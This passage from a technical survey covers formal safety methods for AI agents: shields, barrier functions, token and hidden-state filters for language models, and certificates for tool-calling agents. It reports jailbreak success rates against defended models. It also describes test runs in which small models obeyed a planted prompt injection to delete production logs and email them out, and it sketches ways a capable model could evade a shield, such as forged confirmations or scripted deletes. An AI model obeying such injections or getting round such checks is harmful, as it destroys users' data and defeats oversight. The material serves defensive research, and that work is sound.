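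An enforceable rule protects only against the actions it covers. To enforce the first rule, the designer must identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with access to a command line could upload a file, push it to a shared repository or encode it in a web request. If the rule covers only email, data can leak by these other routes even when the monitor enforces the rule perfectly.

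Stopping the agent must also be harmless. It often is when a program is about to read a file, but a car travelling at 100 km/h keeps moving after its controller is shut off. A physical system therefore needs a shield that checks what could happen after each action, and so does a software agent that is halfway through moving a database.

### Bounding the probability of harm

The game treats every possible outcome as one the environment might choose, so even a one-in-a-million chance of harm rules out an action. For a robot that sometimes slips, this might rule out every action. The designer can then limit the probability of harm instead. This requires a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.

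Let V_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching harm within k steps from state s. It is 1 for harmful states, and V_0 is 0 for all others. Value iteration computes the rest one step at a time:

V_k(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

The sum for an action is the probability of harm if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. A simple probabilistic shield permits the action if this probability is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates these probabilities once, before training, for a grid world in which the agent can slip into lava.

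Suppose the agent has a single action, which causes harm with an estimated probability of 2% and otherwise changes nothing. Then V_1 is 2%, V_2 is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.96%, and V_10 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%. If the designer allows a 20% chance of harm over ten steps, the action passes.

But the 2% is only an estimate. A robust Markov decision process replaces each set of probabilities with an uncertainty set U(s, a), and value iteration uses the worst member:

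V_k(s) = min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

If the uncertainty set lets two percentage points of probability move from the harmless outcome to harm, the worst-case probability of harm is 4% per step. Over ten steps it is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5%, about 15 points higher than without that shift, and the action fails.

When the uncertainty set is an interval for each outcome, finding the worst case is easy. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.90 to 0.98, causes minor damage with probability 0.01 to 0.08, and causes harm with probability 0.01 to 0.04. The later chance of harm is 5% after success and 30% after minor damage. The program first gives each outcome its lower limit, which leaves 0.08 to distribute. It adds 0.03 to harm, which reaches its upper limit of 0.04, and the remaining 0.05 to minor damage, which rises to 0.06. The worst-case probability of harm is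 therefore 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.04 = 10.3%.

### Risk budgets and shields learned from samples

A threshold on each action's risk doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the agent can either wait, which is risk-free, or take an action with a 2% chance of harm. A 20% threshold permits the action at every step, because taking it once and then waiting forever has a 2% chance of harm. But an agent that takes the action at every step has an 87% chance of causing harm within 100 steps.

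Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a budget for the probability of harm that the agent spends as it acts. Harm uses up a budget of 1, and every other possible next state gets a budget at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from there. The shield permits an action only if the worst-case average of the next budgets is no larger than the current one. For an action with a worst-case risk of 4% and a current budget of 20%, this means

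0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × (next budget) ≤ 0.20

so the next budget is at most 16.7%. After five such actions 1.9% remains, which is too little for a sixth, and the agent has to wait. A shield that trusted the 2% estimate would permit the action 11 times. If the true risk were 4%, the chance of harm would then be 36%.

Every policy the shield permits provably stays within the overall budget for all probabilities in the uncertainty sets. Under further assumptions, the shield also permits a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one. The agent can randomise between a safe action and a risky one to use up its remaining budget.

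Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the uncertainty sets from samples, computing a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability, for each outcome of each action. If 8 of 400 trials caused harm, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. To keep the chance of harm over ten steps within 20%, the upper limit must be below 2.2%, which would take roughly 20,000 trials at the same rate of harm. Because an interval can miss the true probability, the guarantee has the two layers of probability described at the start.

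Samples can't prove that an outcome is impossible, because a rare outcome may not have occurred yet. The designer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible outcome.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state and 95% confidence overall. In a version of Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost, and its chance of being caught must be at most 5%. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields met it throughout. They were overcautious at first, but their rewards rose as samples accumulated. In a version where 10% of the agent's moves go wrong, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet even a 50% limit.

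Each safety measurement used 15 test episodes. Fifteen safe episodes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 18%, so for a 5% limit, the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests.

The method also assumes a simulator in which the designer can try every action in every state. Repeating a dangerous action 20,000 times on a real robot is impractical. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses agents that learn only from recorded data, but a careful operator's records will contain few examples of dangerous actions, so the intervals for those actions will be wide. The same difficulty arises when the confidence sets come from a language-model agent's logs.

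### When the agent cannot see the state

The shields described so far look up the current state in a table. If an agent cannot tell which of several states it is in, a shield could permit only the actions allowed in all of them, as the shield of Scarbro and colleagues does. But this can lead the agent into a trap. Suppose a robot that can't turn back is in one of two identical-looking corridors. Each ends in a junction with a pit on one side, on the left in one corridor and on the right in the other. An ordinary shield permits "forward" in both corridors, because a robot that knew which corridor it was in could turn away from the pit. A robot that can't tell the corridors apart would reach the junction without knowing which way to turn.

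Running the removal algorithm on sets of possible states fixes this. No action is safe in every state of the set containing both junctions, so the algorithm removes that set and then deletes "forward" in the corridor. The robot then has to wait or look for a clue. The drawback is that there can be many sets to check, since 20 states have over a million non-empty subsets.

Limiting the probability of harm requires more than these sets, because the shield must also account for how likely each state is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that there are infinitely many probability distributions over states, called beliefs, and that earlier shields had not taken partial observability into account.

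### How the number of states grows

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, even when the agent can see everything. Ramadge and Wonham model a user of a shared resource with three states: idle, requesting and using. Two users have 9 joint states, and ten have 59,049. The file-editing agent's predicate abstraction grows in the same way. It can have up to 1,024 states with ten true-or-false facts, and over a billion with thirty.

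Rules that depend on past events add more states. One of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tasks is a grid with 225 cells, in which an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another ten. Tracking this takes 22 memory states, so the shield's model has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states.

More states also require more data. When the possible transitions are unknown, a grid of 225 cells with five actions needs 253,125 confidence intervals. For 95% confidence that all of them hold at once, each can have at most a two in ten million chance of missing the true value. Each interval is then about 2.7 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, and keeping the ordinary width would take about seven times as many samples.

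The most effective remedy is to leave everything that doesn't affect safety out of the shield's model. The Pacman map has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins for every position of Pacman and the ghost. Coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches Pacman. Without them, the shield needs only 4,624 states, while the agent still sees the coins and learns to collect them. The smaller model would be wrong if an omitted fact did affect safety, for example if eating a coin made the ghost faster.

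Designers can also build a separate supervisor for each rule and run them side by side, allowing an event only if every supervisor allows it. For two rules with 20 states each, one combined check covers up to 400 combinations for every state of the system, while two separate checks cover 20 each. The separate supervisors together still block everything that either rule forbids, but if the rules conflict, the system may reach a state from which it can't finish its task. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) pursues a similar idea for agents that can't see the full state.

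## Lipschitz and barrier conditions on a language model's text and hidden states

Barrier functions apply most directly to language models that move robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs a series of small arm movements. These movements are expressed as velocities, so a safety filter can check them as it would check the output of any other robot controller.

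### Barriers inside a robot's motion generator

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, add a barrier to π0.5, a model that plans ten movements at a time. π0.5 starts from ten random movements and refines them over ten rounds. After each round, the filter adds up the movements to predict where the gripper will be after each one. Let h be the gripper's clearance from an obstacle minus a margin of 1 centimetre. The filter requires

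h(next) ≥ 0.1 h(now)

for all ten movements, which is the discrete-time barrier condition with g = 0.9. If the plan violates it, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the ten movements that restores it, and π0.5 continues refining from the corrected plan. A filter that checks only the next movement often intervenes so late that it has to push the arm sharply off course. Checking ten movements allows smaller corrections that start earlier.

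The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS, which filters one movement at a time | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

Correcting the plan during generation improved task completion much more than it improved safety. It also slowed the robot, which took about 300 time steps per run compared with 262 for AEGIS.

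The robot still hit something in 17% of runs, so the proof's assumptions must often have failed. The barrier covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit the obstacle, and the prediction assumes the gripper moves exactly as commanded. The distance formula also measures the gap along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, which is never shorter than the true gap. With the gripper dimensions used in the tests and an obstacle 5 centimetres in radius, the formula can give a gap of 1 centimetre when the true gap is about 2 millimetres.

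These tests had no perception error because English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to find the obstacles with its cameras, so the filter would need an error bound like those described earlier.

### What distance means between texts

When the actions are words, even basic quantities such as distance are hard to define. A Lipschitz bound on the error grows by L for every unit of distance from a tested input. That distance is in metres or radians for a robot, but someone has to choose how to measure it for text.

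A function on a finite set of texts always has a Lipschitz constant, because there are only finitely many slopes between pairs of texts. The set is finite when the length of the texts is limited. But the constant may be useless. Suppose any two different commands are at distance 1, and a function scores commands from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). If at least one command scores 0 and another scores 1, then L = 1. Finding that one command scores 0 then shows only that every other command scores between 0 and 1, which was already known.

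Measuring distance by the number of characters that differ doesn't help much. On Linux, `chmod +w notes.txt` makes a file writable and `chmod -w notes.txt` write-protects it. If the file must stay protected, the first command is harmful and the second harmless, although they differ by one character. L is therefore at least 1, and the error bound again covers the whole range for every untested command. Two commands that delete the same file may also have few characters in common, so testing one would give no information about the other.

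An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Distances between embeddings reflect meaning better than character counts do, but they don't necessarily reflect consequences. If an embedding places the two `chmod` commands 0.05 apart, L must be at least 20, so testing one command gives no information about commands more than 0.05 away. If the embedding gives both commands the same numbers, no Lipschitz constant exists.

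### Lipschitz constants of transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that process tokens (words or pieces of words) using self-attention. A self-attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens, and the weights grow exponentially with the dot products between them. Standard dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

A small example shows why. Take three tokens with the values a, b and −b, and leave out the learned scaling factors. The first token's new value is

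(a e^(a²) + b e^(ab) − b e^(−ab)) / (e^(a²) + e^(ab) + e^(−ab))

At a = 0, the slope of this function with respect to a is (1 + 2b²)/3, which is 1 for b = 1, 67 for b = 10 and about 6,667 for b = 100. Since b can be as large as we like, the slope has no upper bound.

A finite Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs are bounded, and many language models bound them by rescaling each token's numbers before attention. Other variants use attention weights that shrink with the distance between tokens. If the weights in the example are e^(−distance²), the slope at a = 0 never exceeds about 1.65 for any b.

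Even a finite constant may be too large to use. If each layer can at most double the difference between two inputs, 32 layers can multiply it by more than four billion. The constant also limits only how much the network's numbers change, not how much a command's effect changes when one token replaces another.

### Filtering tokens with a text classifier

A barrier function h on text only has to assign a number to each text, because the discrete-time condition compares h before and after a step. It does not require a distance between texts. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) uses a text classifier as h.

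A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, picking one and adding it to the text. The filter tries out candidate tokens before the model picks one. It blocks a token unless

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − g) h(text)

and then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the filter blocks the first, the other two get 60% and 40%.

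In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, a longer version of the paper, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove that rescaling the permitted tokens' probabilities is the smallest possible change to the model's distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of A, every distribution over them has a divergence of at least −ln A from the original, and rescaling gives exactly −ln A. The filter is the counterpart of the quadratic program that finds the nearest safe action for a robot.

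In Miyaoka and Inoue's example, the goal is to keep the text positive in tone. A sentiment classifier gives each text a positive, a neutral and a negative score, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. If the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, h is 0.5. The next token must then keep h at or above 0.35 with g = 0.3, and at or above 0.1 with g = 0.8. With g = 1, the filter becomes a blacklist that rejects only tokens that make h negative. They tested these three settings on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and reported that the barrier condition achieved the goal with fewer interventions than the blacklist.

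Unlike a safety filter for a robot, this filter has no model error, because adding a token produces exactly the text the filter checked. If h starts non-negative and every added token passes the filter, h provably stays non-negative.

However, the proof is about the classifier's score, which can be wrong. Miyaoka and Inoue note that their classifier was trained on whole texts and may misjudge unfinished ones, such as "It is a". If the opening words make h negative, the condition only requires h to rise towards zero. With g = 0.3 and a starting value of −0.5, h could still be −0.014 after ten tokens.

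Judging unfinished text can also make the filter too strict. A sentence that begins "Everyone says you will be a good researcher, but this is not true" may end in a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore extend the method to look several tokens ahead. A later method, *RBCBF*, can instead return to an earlier point in the text and continue differently. This works only for drafts, because rewriting the text can't undo a command the agent has already executed.

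The filter also needs at least one permitted token at every step. Ending the text can serve as the always-safe action if it leaves h unchanged and non-negative. As with run-time monitors, stopping must also be harmless itself.

### Barriers on a model's internal numbers

Running a separate classifier on many candidate tokens is slow, so other methods intervene in the language model's hidden states. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats a token's passage through the network's layers as continuous motion and controls only the first token. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), its main result is that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a valid control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

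A result that holds for almost every choice of weights may not hold for a particular model. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exceptional weights can differ from one internal state to another, so engineers would have to check the trained model over the whole region where it operates. The paper's own version adds a safety margin that keeps the toxicity score a fixed distance below its limit.

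Singh and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Across 150 runs, the score's median closest distance to the limit was 0.08 with the ordinary barrier filter and 0.34 with the new one. But the new filter's control signal was about 56 times as strong, and the score broke the required margin of 0.1 in 1.3% of runs, which the theorem rules out. The researchers consider it a plausible cause that the simulation updates the control in steps, whereas the theorem assumes continuous control. They describe their guarantees as statements about an idealised model, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

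### How BarrierSteer corrects a hidden state

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barriers to working language models. Its method, BarrierSteer, acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for the latest token. This list has 1,536 entries in the smallest model tested.

Tran and colleagues start with harmful requests and the model's responses to them. Another classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe. Every token's hidden state gets the label of the whole response, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the rest of the response is harmful. This gives about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model. They then train four small networks, h₁ to h₄, so that all four are non-negative at safe hidden states and at least one is negative at each unsafe one.

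A smooth formula combines the four into a single barrier:

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + e^(−κh₃) + e^(−κh₄))

This h never exceeds the smallest of the four, so if h ≥ 0, all four are non-negative. With κ = 100, h is at most 0.014 below the smallest.

To apply the barrier condition, the method also needs a rule for how the hidden state x changes. BarrierSteer assumes the simplest one, dx/dt = u, which means that the hidden state moves exactly as commanded. The difference between the hidden states of the last two tokens serves as the proposed action. If any of the four networks is negative at the current hidden state, the software finds the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies

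dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that sets the strength of the correction. With one combined barrier, the solution is the closed-form filter described earlier. The software adds the corrected action to the previous token's hidden state, replaces the current hidden state with the result, and lets the model continue.

Suppose h was 0.5 at the previous token and is −0.3 at the current one, so the proposed change is −0.8. With α = 0.1, the condition requires a change of at least +0.03. If h is linear in this region, the corrected hidden state has h = 0.53 and is back in the safe set. But if h was already −0.3 at the previous token, the same correction raises it only to −0.27.

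This assumed rule lets the filter move the hidden state in any direction and by any amount, so almost any smooth classifier qualifies as a barrier. In the same way, x − 1 qualifies for a vehicle that can set its speed at will.

### Attack success, utility and speed

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four open models against ten methods of writing prompts that get a model to produce harmful content. The barriers' training data included prompts from nine of the methods, though the tests used different harmful requests. The tenth was an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model, and it was not part of the training data. The table shows results without and with BarrierSteer:

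| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

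The known attacks almost always failed, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against Gemma. These models are small and no longer current, and Tran and colleagues don't claim the method is ready for frontier systems.

Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by less than two percentage points, but Qwen's maths score fell by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method preserves utility. Qwen also solved only 13.0% of the maths problems with a much weaker correction (α = 0.001).

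The strength of the correction, α, also differed between models. The paper gives α = 0.01 for this comparison, but the Ministral and Llama results match those it lists elsewhere for α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, the known attacks succeeded against Ministral 8.6% of the time and the adaptive attack 61%. If the researchers chose the strength for each model after seeing these results, the table is too favourable. With a stronger correction, α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests.

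BarrierSteer is fast because it uses a formula instead of a search. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for SaP, the most similar earlier method. In a test of whole responses, BarrierSteer increased generation time by about 12%.

Calculating the direction of the correction seems to matter. When the researchers used the same barriers only to decide when to push Gemma's hidden state in a fixed direction, the known attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time. Removing a fixed direction from the hidden state instead gave a success rate of 12.5%.

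#### Combining fourteen barriers

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them. Qwen's share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14. They present this as consistent with their theorem, but there seems to be another explanation for the numbers.

The combined barrier used κ = 0.01. With 14 barriers, h is then at least ln(14)/0.01 = 264 below their average, so h ≥ 0 requires the barriers to average at least 264. Training does not push them that high, because it stops rewarding higher values at safe hidden states once they reach zero. The combined safe set is therefore probably empty, and each correction is a very strong push. With κ = 50, the combined barrier is within about 0.05 of the smallest one, as intended, but 7.6% of responses were harmful, more than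 with a single barrier. The published results for this experiment omit utility scores, so the strong push may reduce harm by making the responses useless.

### Hidden states, text and consequences

According to the theorem behind BarrierSteer, if the hidden state moves as assumed, a correction keeps it in the learned safe set or moves it closer to that set. Tran and colleagues state in their appendix that this is not a worst-case safety guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a barrier that classifies every possible response correctly, and no finite set of examples can ensure this. They also note that later layers can produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the barrier classifies as safe.

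They describe the assumed motion as a local approximation for one step at a time and acknowledge that a single correction may leave the hidden state outside the safe set. The approximation is hard to justify even for one step. A robot's next position is close to its last one because the robot has to travel between them. A language model computes a new hidden state for each token from that token and the text before it, so two successive hidden states can be far apart.

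Choosing a token adds a discontinuity between the hidden state and the text. Suppose the software picks the token with the highest score, and "keep" scores 2.00 while "delete" scores 1.99. A change of 0.02 in either score can reverse the decision, so a tiny change in the hidden state can produce the opposite command. BarrierSteer checks the resulting hidden state only after the new token has been added to the text. Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter avoids this problem by checking each candidate before the model picks one.

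Neither method can determine whether a command is safe to execute if that depends on facts missing from the text. Suppose the file-editing agent reads a log that lists last night's backup as successful and writes a command to delete the original files. The command is harmless if the log is right, but it destroys the only copy if the log is wrong. The text is the same in both cases, so the hidden states and the barrier's value are also the same. No barrier on text or hidden states, however well trained, can permit the command in the first case and block it in the second. To do that, the software has to check whether the backup exists.

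## Certificates for language-model agents that call tools

The safety of a tool call can depend on facts that the text doesn't contain, such as whether a backup exists. A guarantee for a tool-calling agent therefore has to cover those facts and how each call changes them. Baheri and Wei construct such a guarantee by treating the language model as a black box and placing a shield between it and its tools. They use ordinary logs to compute an upper bound on the probability that any controller behind the shield causes irreversible harm before the task ends.

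### From a transcript to 96 cases

The engineer first chooses the facts that matter for safety. The main test, a simulated file system, uses four: whether the agent is in the protected production directory, whether it can write there, whether it has received confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. These four yes-or-no answers reduce every transcript, however long, to one of 16 states. The engineer also lists the types of tool call, which here are read, chmod (change permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. The 16 states and six calls make 96 pairs, few enough for a program to analyse every one.

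An engineer can define types of calls more narrowly than by tool name. If deleting a temporary file and deleting a database have different consequences, the engineer can make them separate types or record the difference in the state. The model is wrong if a relevant detail is missing from both the type and the state.

HALT ends the episode and hands control to a person. The shield permits HALT in every state, so the agent always has a permitted action, unlike the vehicle with weak brakes. If the language model proposes a forbidden call, the software can either halt immediately or block the call and ask the model again. The guarantee holds in both cases because it applies only to calls that execute.

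For each pair, the engineer must also list every state that could come next. The logs provide the probabilities but not this list. The certificate is invalid if the list omits a possible state, while extra states only make it looser.

### Confidence sets from logs

The program counts how often each outcome followed each pair in the logs. It then surrounds this estimate with all the probability distributions that the data can't rule out. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and the set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes within a radius β of the estimate:

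β = √( (2/n) ln( (2^k − 2) R/δ ) )

In this formula, n is the number of logged outcomes used for the pair, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the allowed probability that at least one of the sets does not contain the true next-state probabilities. The formula applies when k is at least 2. A call with only one possible outcome needs no estimate, so its radius is zero.

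With two outcomes, 96 pairs, a 5% failure probability and 4,000 samples, the radius is about 0.064. Moving probability from one outcome to the other counts twice in the distance, so at most 3.2 percentage points can move. If a call misfired in 12% of its logged uses, the program must allow for a misfire rate of up to 15.2%.

The agent's actions in the logs depended on earlier outcomes, so the number of times it used a tool may also depend on them. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after the tool's first failure. A formula for a fixed sample size doesn't apply in that case. Baheri and Wei therefore choose the sample size n for each pair before examining any logs and use only the first n outcomes.

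If a pair has fewer than n logged outcomes, its set contains every distribution over the listed next states. If harm is one of those states, the program must treat it as certain. The shield can therefore block dangerous calls that never appear in the logs.

The formula is loose for rare harms. If a call that could destroy data never did so in 4,000 logged uses, the radius still allows a 3.2% chance of harm per use, or 28% over ten uses. Lowering the ten-use bound to 5% would take about 158,000 logged uses. With the same 4,000 logs, the exact binomial intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would limit the risk to about 0.2% per use. However, the looser formula still bounds the average distribution if the probabilities vary from one use to the next, which the usual proof for exact intervals doesn't cover.

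### The bound and the search for a shield

Robust value iteration then computes the worst-case probability of harm within k steps:

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of max over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

where C(s, a) is the confidence set. The robust shields described earlier assumed that the agent would take the safest available action. Here the calculation assumes the most dangerous permitted call at every step, because it has to hold for any controller. A controller that remembers the whole transcript or acts at random cannot do worse than this.

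If the result for the starting state is at most ε, the operator can use the logs to certify that risk limit with confidence 1 − δ, whichever controller runs behind the shield. They can therefore replace the language model without recomputing anything, as long as the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same.

The algorithm searches for a shield that meets the limit by starting with every call permitted and removing one call in one state at a time. It selects removals based on how much they reduce risk and how often a reference agent uses the call, with priority for those that leave the goal reachable. The search always succeeds, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, but it may not find the least restrictive shield. The same logs can be used to choose and certify the shield, because the confidence sets hold for all pairs at once and so remain valid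 whichever calls the algorithm removes.

### The grid test

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent has to travel between opposite corners without entering a three-by-three unsafe block in the middle, and 16% of its moves slip. Without a shield, the worst controller enters the block almost every time. The limit was a 10% chance of harm within 16 steps. For each log size, they drew 100 data sets, built a new shield from each and computed its true worst-case risk:

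| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk | Data sets within certificate and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

The bound held every time, but it was about 9 to 38 times the true risk. Such a loose bound makes the shield more restrictive. One shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used every logged outcome instead of discarding the surplus. Shields built from more data had a higher true risk because smaller confidence sets let the algorithm permit more moves. For a fixed shield, the certified risk fell from 18.9% with 3,000 episodes to 2.3% with 120,000.

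### Five shields from the same logs

In the simulated file system, the agent has to make an authorised change to a production file. Each read has a 50% chance of obtaining confirmation, and 12% of calls misfire. Harm occurs if the agent gains write access to production before confirmation and then writes or deletes, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then uses the send tool. The logs contain 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that did neither. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against an adversarial controller, averaging over 200 repetitions:

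| Shield | Certified risk | Harm under adversarial controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent in the logs | 0% for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any call seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian confidence intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that relied on the estimates failed because the logs contained no harm, so every harmful path had an estimated probability of zero. The robust shield had to forbid only four of the 96 pairs. The careful agent succeeded 99% of the time behind all five shields, but its success rate is a poor measure of how restrictive they are, since it rarely if ever needed the forbidden calls. An agent that approached the task differently might be unable to finish it with 77 pairs forbidden.

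The certified risk of zero depends on the engineer's lists of possible outcomes. As the 4,000 harmless uses showed, counting alone cannot reduce the risk of a listed outcome to zero. The bound can be zero only if, according to the lists, no sequence of permitted calls leads to harm. If the engineer had overlooked an outcome, such as a write that follows a link and overwrites a protected file, the certified risk would still have been zero.

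### Seven controllers behind one shield

In the next experiment, language models replaced the scripted agent, but the shield stayed the same. The controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models, each at two settings for randomness, and each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows five of the seven controllers:

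| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, with shield | Task success, no shield | Task success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. This gives 95% confidence that each controller's rate of harm is below 2% and that the average rate across controllers is below 0.29%.

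The less random 7B model caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of the 39 episodes. The shield blocked the delete call in all 39 and left the model's success rate unchanged. The 3B model did much better with the shield. It tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, but when the software blocked this call and prompted it again, it often asked for the confirmation. The 1.5B model started with the same forbidden call every time and never completed the task.

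These models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's ability, and the simulation seems to satisfy its assumptions by design, so the 1,050 episodes add little evidence for the bound. Running a stronger model on a real computer would test the assumptions. Such a model might, for example, use a permitted write to put a delete command in a script that another program runs later, which the six simulated tools don't seem to make possible.

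### Which errors the certificate covers

The certificate's bound is a worst case over all controllers, so it covers any error in the choice of action, whether the language model is incompetent, hijacked by a prompt injection or deliberately hostile. Errors in carrying out a call, such as a wildcard that expands to too many files, count as outcomes of the call, and the engineer must list them.

The confidence sets cover model error in the probabilities. They do not cover a missing outcome.

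The certificate does not cover perception error. The shield uses the predicates to look up the permitted calls, so if a predicate is wrong, it looks up the wrong state. If a forged email leads the software to record a confirmation that nobody gave, the shield permits the write and the certificate no longer applies. If an engineer could show that the predicates are wrong in at most a fraction p of runs under any controller, the total risk would be at most ε + p. But p measured in ordinary runs would not hold against an attacker who looks for ways to cause a misreading.

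Baheri and Wei do allow for cases where the predicates are right but the rest of the transcript still affects what happens next. If that remainder can change the outcome distribution for any pair by a distance of at most η, the bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. With ten steps and η = 0.01, this adds up to 5 percentage points, the entire risk limit in the file-system test. This allowance does not cover reading the wrong state, whatever the value of η.

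### The four assumptions

The theorem assumes that harm is permanent, that stopping is safe, and that the environment responds the same way to every controller. It also assumes that the predicates make the process Markov, meaning the current state and call determine the probabilities of what happens next.

The engineer can easily ensure permanence by defining a predicate that stays true once harm has occurred. But the certificate then treats all harms alike, so losing one file counts as much as losing the whole disk.

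The assumption that stopping is safe fails for an agent halfway through moving a database. The engineer could treat HALT as an ordinary call with its own risk of harm. But then even a shield that permits only HALT might exceed the risk limit, and the search could end without a certified shield.

The certificate is supposed to remain valid when the model is replaced, but people may respond differently to a different model. A file system responds to a delete command in the same way whichever model issued it. In the simulation, each read obtains confirmation with 50% probability under every controller, but a persuasive model might get approval from a real employee much more often than the model in the logs did. Replacing the model would then change the probabilities on which the certificate is based.

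The Markov assumption fails if, for example, a service locks an account after three failed attempts and no predicate counts them. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the outcomes of a call in a given state also depend on the previous state. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 testable pairs in the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the confirmation predicate, four of the seven testable pairs showed dependence, so the test can detect a missing fact.

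Baheri and Wei acknowledge that the test can refute a set of predicates but can never certify that no fact is missing. Only 15 of the file system's 96 pairs had enough data to test, and the test may entirely miss dependence on earlier parts of the transcript. It is also too imprecise for the bound. The largest difference it measured in the file-system logs was 0.08, well within what chance would produce, but using 0.08 as η would add 40 percentage points to the ten-step risk. Baheri and Wei also warn that an engineer who adds predicates after a failed test should certify the shield on separate logs.

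### Policies proved in Lean

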